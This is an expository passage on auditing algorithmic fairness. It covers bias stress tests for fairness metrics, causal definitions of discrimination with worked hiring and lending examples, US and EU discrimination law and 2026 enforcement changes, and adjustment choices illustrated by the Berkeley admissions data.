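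On clean test records, Legast and colleagues found that label bias badly damaged both accuracy and fairness, while selection bias did little harm to models with plenty of data and informative variables, except at extreme strengths. They conclude that selection bias causes more trouble in evaluating models than in training them. The results of Hinnefeld and colleagues might instead suggest that selection bias is the more serious problem, since most metrics reacted to it more strongly when base rates were unequal.

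Ceccon and colleagues' finding about missing people has exceptions. They removed people at random, which leaves the make-up of the remaining group unchanged. Legast and colleagues also found that random removal had a negligible effect. But when they cut the Open University variables from 17 to 9, leaving out the most informative ones, both self-selection and malicious selection made the models unfair. An auditor therefore needs to know which members of a group are missing as well as how many.

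Biased test records can also reverse the ranking of models. In the science course data with label bias, changing the model's least confident predictions until selection rates were equal was one of the best methods when tested on clean records, but it seemed to perform poorly on biased ones. Deleting the protected attribute looked good on biased records but greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones. It generally worked well in the other datasets, where the biased labels affected a smaller share of students. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) reports a similar reversal on a school dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods that balanced accuracy and fairness better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

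The right repair also depends on the type of bias. Equalising selection rates helped against label bias, but under malicious selection it made the models unfair to the advantaged group. Reweighing, which gives some training records more weight so that group and label become unrelated, worked well against the two harmful kinds of selection bias.

All the datasets that Legast and colleagues used had nearly equal base rates, so their results apply mainly to the easier situation in Experiment A. None of the three studies compares metric values for the same models on clean and biased data when base rates are far apart, the situation in which Hinnefeld and colleagues had the most trouble with the metrics.

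### Running the test on an auditor's own records

An auditor can run this kind of test with ordinary software. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, describe a Python library for the purpose, and Legast and colleagues have published their code. Taking the best of the designs above, the procedure for a lender's files would be:

1. Choose the starting data. Records with independently checked labels are best. Shuffling the protected attribute among applicants, as in Experiment A, guarantees equal base rates but destroys the proxies, so it says little about a model that never sees the attribute.
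2. Set aside the test records before adding any bias, and keep a clean copy and a copy to bias.
3. Add one bias at a time, at several strengths starting from zero. *FairSelect* (2026) does this for clinical predictions with a series of synthetic datasets, each of which isolates one source of bias.
4. Train the model the way the lender does, compute every metric on both copies, and repeat with different random splits.

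The results show how large a bias has to be before a metric detects it. If flipping 20% of one group's repayment labels barely moves the metric, finding no bias in the real files is weak evidence that there is none. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect after correction for multiple testing. They also added disparities of known size, and their measurements tracked those sizes, so insensitivity is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

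This reasoning is harder to apply to a lender's files, which may already be biased. If a fifth of group b's repayers already have the wrong label and the auditor flips the labels of a fifth of the rest, 36% are mislabelled, but the auditor will record 20%. Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using only synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in the real data. An auditor who uses real data without that understanding has to assume that the added bias affects the model in the same way as the bias already there.

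Small choices in building the test can also decide its outcome. Medical statisticians have found this with plasmode simulation, which combines resampled real records with an invented effect of known size. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (Shaw, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) compared two approaches. The first resamples patients together with the treatment they received, and the second resamples patients and assigns treatments afresh. In one scenario, the first approach made the bias of some sound methods look about ten times larger or worse, because each patient always has the same treatment in the simulated data and no chance of receiving the other.

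*Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2018) tested whether simulations built from a dataset can show which method will work best on that dataset. It used a job training programme that had assigned places at random, so the researchers knew how each method actually performed. The simulations were no better than random choice at picking the method with the least bias, and were often worse. In one case the method they picked was on average 30 to 37 times worse than the best one. Advani and colleagues recommend running several methods and looking at the range of answers. Their study concerned estimates of treatment effects, not fairness metrics, but an auditor who adds bias to a lender's files relies on the same kind of inference.

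Even a well-built test shows only how a given bias would change the metrics, and several biases can change them in the same way. An auditor could start with data in which both groups do equally good work and reproduce the promotion records from the previous section either by making some ratings wrong or by removing some workers. A match therefore wouldn't show which of the two had happened at the company.

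## Stating which effect of race or sex is to be measured

Even an auditor with complete records and correct labels has to decide what "biased" means before measuring it. Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist applicants for an engineering job. The model recommends everyone who has an engineering degree and has never taken a career break of more than a year. Sex is not one of its inputs. Everyone with the degree would do the job well, nobody else would, and career breaks make no difference to the work. These are the invented figures for 100 men and 100 women:

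| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, no break (recommended) | 54 | 20 |
| Degree, break | 6 | 20 |
| No degree, no break | 36 | 30 |
| No degree, break | 4 | 30 |

In the causal graph, arrows lead from sex to the degree and to career breaks, and from both to the recommendation. If no confounder links sex to the other variables, the differences between the men and the women are effects of sex.

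### Five quantities from one table

In the formulas below, m and w stand for men and women, D for having the degree and B for having taken a break. Ŷ(m) is the decision an applicant would receive as a man, and D(m) and B(m) are the values of D and B the same applicant would have as a man.

The total effect compares the recommendation rate if every applicant were a man with the rate if every applicant were a woman:

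P(Ŷ(m) = 1) − P(Ŷ(w) = 1)

It is 54% − 20%, or 34 percentage points. The definition of fairness by Khademi and colleagues quoted earlier requires it to be zero.

The natural direct effect covers only the path from sex straight to the decision. Applicants keep the degrees and breaks they would have as women, but the model treats them as men:

P(Ŷ(m, D(w), B(w)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(w) = 1)

Because the model doesn't use sex, this is 20% − 20%, or zero.

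A path-specific effect changes sex along one chosen path. For career breaks, applicants keep the degrees they would have as women but have the breaks they would have as men:

P(Ŷ(w, D(w), B(m)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(w) = 1)

Then 40% have the degree, 90% of those have no break, and the model recommends 36%, a gain of 16 points. The same calculation for degrees gives 10 points. These add up to 26, not 34, because some women would be recommended only if both their degree and their break changed. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) uses formulas of this kind, which start from one group and change it towards the other. If we start from the men and give them the women's breaks, the effect is 24 points instead of 16. Both figures assume that the degree a person would have as one sex is unrelated to the breaks the same person would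 have as the other, and no data can check this assumption.

Counterfactual fairness concerns individual applicants. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, define it with a set of background factors, U, that describe a person and that sex does not influence. X stands for the person's measured characteristics. For a woman with characteristics x, the condition is:

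P(Ŷ(w, U) = 1 | X = x, A = w) = P(Ŷ(m, U) = 1 | X = x, A = w)

The same must hold for every x and for men. In other words, the prediction would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different but the background factors had not. One way to achieve this is to use only information that sex doesn't influence. If being male adds ten points to a test score, for example, the model can subtract ten from every man's score, so that a man with 70 and a woman with 60 get the same prediction.

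The employer's model isn't counterfactually fair, but the table doesn't show how many decisions depend on sex. If all 20 recommended women would also be recommended as men, 34 of the 100 women would get a different decision as men. If none of the 20 would, the number is 74, because 54 women would gain a recommendation and 20 would lose one. Even a perfect experiment could not determine the number, since nobody observes the same applicant as both a man and a woman. In an extreme case given by Loftus and colleagues, half the population would get a positive prediction only as members of one group and the other half only as members of the other, so the total effect is zero even though every prediction depends on group.

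The last quantity is the gap among people with the same true outcome. With G = 1 for applicants who would do the job well, it is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, A = m) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, A = w)

The model recommends 54 of the 60 men who would do well (90%) and 20 of the 40 such women (50%), a gap of 40 points. This is the equal opportunity gap, computed with the true outcome instead of the recorded label. In economics, *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) calls a disparity among equally qualified people total discrimination, and divides it into a direct part and a systemic part that arises from other decisions or circumstances. In this example, all 40 points are systemic. One of the paper's field experiments found that racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring.

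Changes to the employer's rule also affect the five quantities differently. The employer could just stop penalising career breaks, or it could also recommend a random third of the women without a degree, so that it recommends 60% of each sex.

| Percentage points in men's favour | Degree and no break | Degree only | Degree, plus a third of other women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 34 | 20 | 0 |
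| Natural direct effect | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Effect through breaks | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect through degrees | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Gap among people who would do well | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Counterfactual fairness has no row because it is a condition on individuals, and all three rules violate it.

With the degree-only rule, the model predicts good work perfectly, so it satisfies equalized odds. But some women would have had the degree, and so the job, if they had been men. Loftus and colleagues doubt that equalized odds is desirable here, because a model that reproduces an outcome influenced by sex also reproduces the influence. An employer might answer that it needs engineers who can do the work now, and the same figures are consistent with both positions.

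Each quantity also needs a stated population, because the effect among all residents of a city can differ from the effect among people the police have already stopped.

### Which paths are acceptable

Binkyte and colleagues divide mediators into explaining variables, which play the same role as the resolving variables described earlier, and proxy variables, which don't justify a difference between groups. In their example, an employer treats applicants with different political beliefs differently. They accept a difference that arises from applicants' records of community service, but not one from their home addresses. For the engineering job, the degree would be an explaining variable and the career break a proxy.

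*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2024) defines a bias as an unjustified direct effect of one variable on another, and a disparity as an effect along any path that includes a bias. By these definitions, the engineering employer has a career-break bias, which produces a sex disparity in hiring. Traag and Waltman say that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that cannot be answered from data.

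The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same path. Suppose that fewer women have engineering degrees because universities unfairly rejected them. Under Traag and Waltman's definition, that one unjustified arrow makes everything downstream unfair, including the results of the degree-only rule. This definition suits someone judging the state of the labour market. Binkyte and colleagues consider the difference transmitted along a path justified if the path contains at least one explaining variable, which suits someone deciding whether to blame the employer.

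### What US and EU law prohibit

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a group without adequate justification. Xiang points out in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that the statutes define discrimination causally, as decisions made "because of" a protected attribute.

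The direct effect is the closest match for disparate treatment. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, makes this connection by citing the *Carson* opinion, as Phenomenal World (2019) recounts. But the match is imperfect. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) notes that under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a worker need only show that sex or race was a motivating factor in a practice, even if other factors also motivated it. An employer could be motivated by a woman's sex and still have made the same decision about a man, so the direct effect on that decision would be zero.

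For disparate impact, the relevant cause is the employer's practice. Traag and Waltman describe *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which a court found that the company's business needs did not justify requiring a high-school diploma. Xiang reports that in *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court required "robust causality" between a policy and the disproportionate outcome. The engineering employer could estimate the effect of its rule by comparing it with the degree-only rule. Dropping the career-break criterion would reduce the gap in recommendation rates from 34 points to 20, so the criterion causes 14 points of the gap. The path-specific figures for breaks, 16 and 24, are different because they measure the effect of sex along a path rather than the effect of a rule on the gap.

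EU directives make a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a ground such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The direct effect corresponds roughly to direct discrimination if the auditor holds fixed whatever makes two situations comparable. Indirect discrimination again requires a judgement about whether the criterion is justified. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that experts draw the causal graph and classify its mediators for a court, but they point out that people who allege algorithmic discrimination often cannot get the evidence they need.

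An employer that tries to remove an indirect effect may create a direct one. The rule that recommends extra women has a total effect of zero, but it treats men and women with the same record differently. Xiang describes a tension in US law between anti-classification, the principle that decisions should not differ by protected attribute, and anti-subordination, the principle that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups even if that requires considering group membership.

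### US enforcement in late 2026

US federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made its enforcement a low priority, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) instructed its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) reports. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which applies to organisations that receive federal money.

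Other agencies followed in 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department now treats school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule at the health department. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the EEOC was close to withdrawing decades-old hiring guidelines.

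Title VII still prohibits disparate impact, and workers can still sue under it (McGuireWoods, 2025). The Supreme Court has settled that private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so the loss of federal enforcement matters more there. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact framework is unconstitutional, but employers remain liable under Title VII and under state and local laws (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). Fourteen state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity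 Act. Two organisations sued over this on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

The June opinion still allows data on disparities as evidence that may point to intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Such data must be used with care, because the engineering employer has a 34-point gap even though the direct effect is zero. A direct effect doesn't prove intent either, since a model can learn one from biased ratings.

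### Can race or sex be a cause?

All the causal quantities above assume that it makes sense to ask what decision a woman would have received as a man. The statistician Paul Holland restricted causes to things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment, which seems to exclude race and sex. Others, including Pearl, reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it, as the moon causes tides.

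That reply still leaves the imagined change vague. Traag and Waltman ask whether a man imagined as a woman should also have different clothes, hair and jewellery. They have no definitive answer, but they don't think researchers should abandon the subject. They say the same difficulty arises with other causes, such as whether a scientific paper is interdisciplinary, since it is hard to change that without also changing the paper's topic or style.

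Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if someone could make the change. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that one could alter without affecting the others. In a graph of university admissions, for example, sex has one arrow to the choice of department and another to the admission decision. To measure the direct effect of sex on admission, a researcher changes sex and holds the department fixed.

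They argue that some of these supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category, and they compare it to religion. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than an effect of some separate property of being Catholic. If every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something else, and we would have no reason to expect the category to influence decisions as it does now. Similarly, they argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it currently means to be a man or a woman, so a calculation that removes this association describes people in a different society.

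Their other example is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer acts arbitrarily and perhaps cruelly, but we would not put this in the same moral category as sex discrimination, because nothing else in people's lives depends on their earlobes. Sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong because sex also affects people's education, careers and social standing. Analysts who use a causal graph treat those effects as indirect and set them aside to measure the "real" discrimination.

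If interrupting a career to care for children is part of what it means, socially, to be a woman, then the engineering employer acts on sex when it penalises career breaks, and the direct effect of zero is misleading. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't conclude that every such practice is wrong, because that conclusion also requires a moral theory. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes an action and evaluates it.

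The objection is most damaging to quantities that require a changed society, such as the recommendation rate if women took as few career breaks as men. It is less damaging to the question of how one employer responds to a single altered application, because altering one application doesn't change what sex means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can alter a trait for one individual, but they deny that the result isolates the effect of the trait from the meaning of the category.

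### Three replies and what they give up

One option is to measure the effect of perceived race. A researcher can't assign someone a race but can change what a decision-maker believes about it, for example by changing the name on a CV. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, say that such a study must specify how the perception arises, because a name and a postcode may have different effects, and when it arises. The timing determines what the researcher may hold fixed, because anything that happens after the perception may result from discrimination. For example, if interviewers score women unfairly and a researcher compares men and women with the same score, the final hiring decision may look fair. Starting the analysis later makes ignorability more plausible, because more variables are fixed by then, but Rahmattalabi and Xiang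 acknowledge that the study then can't detect earlier discrimination.

Perceived race may not be separable from other perceptions. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which names associated with Black people also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. Holding those beliefs fixed removes part of the effect if they are part of perceiving race, but if they are separate, the effect is distorted unless they are held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that many researchers decide whether to hold such beliefs fixed according to which reactions they consider discriminatory, while presenting the result as a neutral measurement. They don't reject tests for discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend a theory of what race is and what counts as fair treatment.

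In another reply, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that researchers treat race as a cluster of components and study those that can vary. A researcher might compare reactions to two accents or two neighbourhoods. This makes the imagined change precise, but it no longer yields a single effect of race. A researcher can't infer the effect of a neighbourhood from the effect of an accent, and the two may interact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection may also apply here, since listeners may react largely to what they think an accent indicates about the speaker.

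A third option is to report disparities and make no claim about what race or sex causes. The engineering employer's auditor could report that the model recommends 54% of men and 20% of women and that, among applicants who would do well, it recommends 90% of men and 50% of women. Readers can understand these figures without imagining the same applicant as a different sex. But the figures don't show why the gaps exist or whether the employer acted because of sex.

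An auditor who rejects sex as a cause can still ask what effect the employer's rule has. The employer can drop the career-break criterion, and doing so would remove the 40-point gap among people who would do well. Studying the rule instead of sex avoids both objections to treating sex as a cause, but it doesn't establish whether the employer adopted the criterion to exclude women.

### A 2026 exchange on equality, equity and causality

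Ying Cheng's 2026 article in *Psychometrika* compares research on the fairness of tests, which began in the 1960s, with research on the fairness of algorithms. In an invited commentary, *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) praises the comparison but says that it concentrates on equality and statistical associations.

Suk distinguishes treating individuals the same from achieving equal outcomes, which people often confuse. In Suk's account, equity aims to reduce unjust gaps in outcomes and may involve treating people differently. Computerised tests that adapt to each person's ability also treat people differently, but developers designed them mainly to measure ability more efficiently, so they may widen a gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged. At the engineering employer, the degree-only rule treats everyone the same and leaves a gap of 20 points, which recommending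 extra women closes by treating women and men differently. Suk calls the aim of reducing gaps a value commitment and agrees with Cheng that researchers should state such commitments openly.

Suk argues that metrics such as equalized odds can detect a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. In Suk's example, members of one group answer a test question correctly less often. In the causal graph, a path from group through ability to the answer is acceptable, because the test is supposed to measure ability. A direct path from group to the answer is unfair, as when the question uses vocabulary that one group rarely encounters. Suk adds that this analysis works only if the graph is accurate and someone can justify treating certain paths as acceptable.

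The commentary does not address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Suk uses socioeconomic status as the example when asking how a person would have performed in a different group. That counterfactual is easier to make precise than one about race, since a policy could raise a family's income.

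## Choosing which differences between groups to adjust for

The engineering employer's model recommends 54% of men and 20% of women. An auditor who compares men and women with the same degree status finds a smaller gap, and one who also matches them on career breaks finds none:

| Adjusted for | Gap in men's favour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 points |
| Degree | 20 points |
| Degree and career breaks | 0 points |

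Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who have the same value of it and then averaging the comparisons. Half of the 200 applicants have the degree. The gap is 40 points among them and zero among the rest, so the adjusted gap is 20 points. All three figures are calculated correctly from the same table, so the auditor needs a way to decide which variables to adjust for.

### The adjustment formula

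Take again the lender that ignores marital status but approves older applicants more often for their longer credit histories. These are invented figures for 1,000 married and 1,000 unmarried applicants:

| | Married | Unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 750 applicants, 70% approved | 250 applicants, 70% approved |
| Younger | 250 applicants, 40% approved | 750 applicants, 40% approved |
| All | 62.5% approved | 47.5% approved |

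The raw gap is 15 points, although marriage makes no difference at either age. It arises because each group's overall rate reflects that group's own mix of ages. The adjustment formula, also called the backdoor formula, gives both groups the same mix:

P(Ŷ(a) = 1) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

The left side is what the approval rate would be if every applicant belonged to group a. To calculate it, the auditor takes group a's approval rate at each value of the adjustment variable Z, multiplies it by the share of all applicants who have that value, and adds the results. Half of all applicants are older, so the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%, or 55%, for both married and unmarried people.

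The result is a causal effect only if Z contains the right variables. An auditor who wants the total effect can choose them from a causal graph as follows:

1. Draw the graph, including any common causes that the files leave out.
2. List the backdoor paths. These are the chains of arrows that link the attribute to the decision and begin with an arrow pointing into the attribute. Here there is one: marital status ← age → credit history → approval.
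3. Pick variables that block every backdoor path. Adjusting for a confounder blocks its path, and so does adjusting for a variable further along the chain. A collider blocks its path until someone adjusts for it, which opens the path.
4. Leave out everything that the attribute influences.
5. Check that both groups have members at every value of the chosen variables, because otherwise there is nobody to compare.

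In this example, adjusting for either age or credit history removes the confounding, so an auditor who doesn't have the applicants' ages could use credit history. But if marriage changes credit histories, for example through joint debts, credit history is also a mediator and the auditor needs the ages. If no set of recorded variables blocks every backdoor path, adjustment cannot identify the effect.

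For race and sex, the second step usually yields few variables. Income, schooling and occupation cannot cause a person's race or sex. Family background is a possible exception for race, since a child's race depends on the parents, whose own race may have affected the wealth they could pass on. Almost everything else in a lender's or employer's files happened later in the person's life. Most of these variables are mediators, although researchers routinely call them "controls", which makes them sound like confounders.

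### How far off the raw gap can be

Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, derived the size of confounding bias. In their example, an automated system selects job candidates, and someone suspects it of favouring those with a particular political belief. A candidate's socio-economic status, Z, influences both how conservative the candidate is, A, and the candidate's selection score, Y. Suppose that the relationships are linear and that all three variables are standardised, meaning that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

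A = bZ + noise

Y = tA + cZ + noise

Here t is the true effect of belief on the score. An analyst who ignores socio-economic status and fits a line predicting Y from A gets a slope equal to the covariance of A and Y, because A has a variance of 1. Substituting the equation for Y gives:

Cov(A, Y) = t × Var(A) + c × Cov(A, Z) = t + bc

The last step uses the fact that the covariance of A and Z is b, so the raw gap is off by b times c.

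With b = 0.5, c = 0.4 and a true effect t = 0.1, the analyst would report 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, three times the true effect. Adjusting for socio-economic status recovers the true effect. The correlation between status and score is c + tb = 0.45, so the standard formula for the adjusted slope gives (0.3 − 0.45 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.1.

The bias vanishes if either arrow is missing. If status made people less conservative, with b = −0.5, the raw slope would be −0.1, which has the wrong sign. With two independent confounders, the products add up, so the biases may reinforce each other or cancel out. Binkytė and colleagues also give a version for yes-or-no variables. When the groups are the same size, it reduces to the difference in the share of older applicants (50 points) times the average approval advantage of being older (30 points), which gives the 15-point gap at the lender.

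Socio-economic status is hard to measure, and Binkytė and colleagues consider what happens when an analyst uses a candidate's postal code instead. If the postal code captures 80% of the variation in status and has no other link to belief or score, adjusting for it gives a slope of 0.15, which leaves a quarter of the original bias.

If the arrow between status and belief is reversed, so that A influences Z with the same strength, every correlation among the three variables stays the same and the raw slope is still t + bc. But Z is now a mediator, so bc is part of the effect of A. An analyst who adjusts for Z will again get 0.1, which is now the direct effect of A and a third of its total effect.

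### Berkeley in 1973

For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed the decisions in *Science* in 1975. Few departments departed significantly from equal treatment, and about as many of them seemed to favour women as men. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments:

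| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four departments and slightly lower rates in two, yet their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within most or all subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but 93% of the women applied to the other four.

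The adjustment formula weights each department by its share of all 4,526 applicants. This gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page, which reverses the gap. The 4-point advantage for women depends on the weights. If both sexes had the women's mix of departments, both rates would be 30%. With the men's mix, they would be 45% for men and 51% for women. The results differ because department A, which strongly favoured women, had only 108 female applicants and so gets little weight in the women's mix. For the women who actually applied, then, sex made no difference on average to their chance of admission once they had chosen a department.

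A simpler example removes these complications. Suppose that a university has two departments, each of which treats the sexes identically:

| | Men applying | Women applying | Admitted, either sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier department | 800 | 200 | 60% |
| Harder department | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Admitted overall | 52% | 28% | |

The raw gap is 24 points. Each department received half of all applicants, so the adjusted rate is 40% for both sexes and the adjusted gap is zero.

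### Department choice is not a confounder

Binkyte and colleagues, whose work divided mediators into explaining and proxy variables, draw department choice at Berkeley as a mediator between sex and admission. Many accounts instead present it as a confounder that created a false impression of bias. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of age and marital status, but the causal graph is different, because age influences whether people are married and department choice doesn't influence sex. Comparing overall admission rates includes the path through department choice, and comparing rates within departments leaves only the direct path.

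At the lender, an adjusted gap of zero means that marriage has no effect on approval. At the two-department university, it means that neither department treats men and women differently, but the total effect of sex is still 24 points. Adjusting for department is therefore appropriate for deciding whether admissions committees discriminated, but not for deciding whether women had the same chance of a place at the university.

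Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that women were disadvantaged before they applied, because their socialisation and education had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The admissions data can't confirm that the cause came before the application. Departments with many places may have discouraged women through their advertising or reputation, in which case the causal path through department choice includes the university's own discrimination.

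The university may also have made one department harder to get into by giving it fewer places. In the two-department example, each department has 1,000 applicants, but one has 600 places and the other 200. If the university gave each department 400 places, both sexes would have an admission rate of 40% and the 24-point gap would disappear. An auditor who compares men and women within departments would not notice that the university had given fewer places to the department most women choose.

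Even the narrower question requires an assumption, which is that nothing influences both department choice and admission. Suppose that women apply to the easier department only if they are very well qualified. In the invented figures below, the department admits the same share of each sex while treating women worse at both levels of qualification:

| Easier department | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
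| Strong applicants | 50% of men, 90% admitted | 80% of women, 70% admitted |
| Weaker applicants | 50% of men, 30% admitted | 20% of women, 20% admitted |
| All | 60% admitted | 60% admitted |

Here department choice is a collider, because both sex and qualifications influence it. Among people who chose this department, women are better qualified than men, even if the sexes are equally qualified overall. The auditor would have to adjust for qualifications as well, but the Berkeley data don't include them.

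### Too few variables and too many

Omitted-variable bias arises when an analyst fails to adjust for a factor that legitimately explains part of a gap. Included-variable bias arises when an analyst adjusts for a factor that doesn't justify a difference, which removes some of the discrimination from the estimate. If the engineering employer can justify requiring a degree, the raw gap of 34 points has omitted-variable bias. The gap of zero has included-variable bias because the analyst matched men and women on career breaks, which have nothing to do with the job.

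Researchers studying discrimination often adjust for many variables. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, describe "kitchen-sink" regressions, which predict a decision from race and a long list of other variables. Researchers then treat any remaining difference by race as evidence of intentional discrimination. Grossman and colleagues object that this method presumes each added variable is an innocent reason for the decision. If a decision-maker uses a neutral-looking factor to discriminate, adjusting for that factor can hide the intent.

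In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court held that a diploma requirement was illegal. Black employees were much less likely than white employees to have a diploma. A regression that adjusted for this difference would compare Black and white employees who both had a diploma or both lacked one, so it might find no gap between them.

Pay studies face the same choice. According to the consultancy Edgeworth Economics' *Omitted Variable Bias's Cousin* (2023), economists usually measure pay gaps as the average difference between men's and women's pay after accounting for other factors, which may include pay grade and department. Suppose a firm pays $80,000 in its senior grade and $50,000 in its junior grade, and 60% of its men and 30% of its women are senior. Men then earn $68,000 on average and women $59,000. Adjusting for grade reduces the $9,000 gap to zero.

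If the men are senior because they have more relevant experience, that zero may be a fair summary. If managers promote men ahead of equally good women, adjusting for grade has hidden the discrimination the study was meant to find. An analyst could adjust for experience and qualifications at the time of hiring, leave out grade, and study promotions separately. But if the company's records measure experience badly, some of the effect of experience on pay will look like an effect of sex. Edgeworth Economics warns about this kind of error, which is the same problem as the one with postal codes.

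An auditor of a lender who leaves out credit history may blame the lender for differences in applicants' ability to repay. An auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood will miss redlining, because the adjustment compares Black and white applicants from the same area. Adjusting for the average default rate at an applicant's school, which Earnest used, would likewise hide any racial gap that the variable itself had produced.

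Experimenters also have to decide how much to hold constant. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study by Ayres and Siegelman in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. The researchers gave the testers similar clothes, similar rental cars and a script, but did not try to remove differences in accent. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The chapter suggests that matching people on so many attributes arguably gives a lower bound on discrimination, because dealers may also react to clothing and speech that they associate with race. The same argument applies to long lists of controls, but only if the analyst has dealt with confounders. A regression with many mediators and a missing confounder could be wrong in either direction.

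### Adjusting for risk alone

Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, proposed a method for decisions that have a clear, measurable purpose. It uses every recorded variable, but only to predict the outcome that the decision-maker is supposed to care about:

1. Estimate each person's risk, such as the chance that a pedestrian is carrying a weapon, from all the available information.
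2. Compare decisions between groups among people with the same estimated risk, without adjusting for anything else.
3. Calculate how far the result would move if decision-makers had seen something relevant that the records omit.

In the second step, Jung and colleagues fit a regression in which the log-odds of the decision equal a group term plus a function of risk. The odds of the decision are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A positive group term means that members of that group face the decision more often than equally risky members of the reference group.

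If an auditor applied this method to the engineering employer and could see how well everyone would do the job, they would find that the degree predicts good work perfectly and that career breaks don't predict it at all, so the risk score would ignore breaks. By comparing men and women with the same score, the auditor would find the 40-point gap among those who would do well, without having to decide in advance which variables were legitimate.

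Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people whom they believed to be carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians:

| Adjusted for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
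|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
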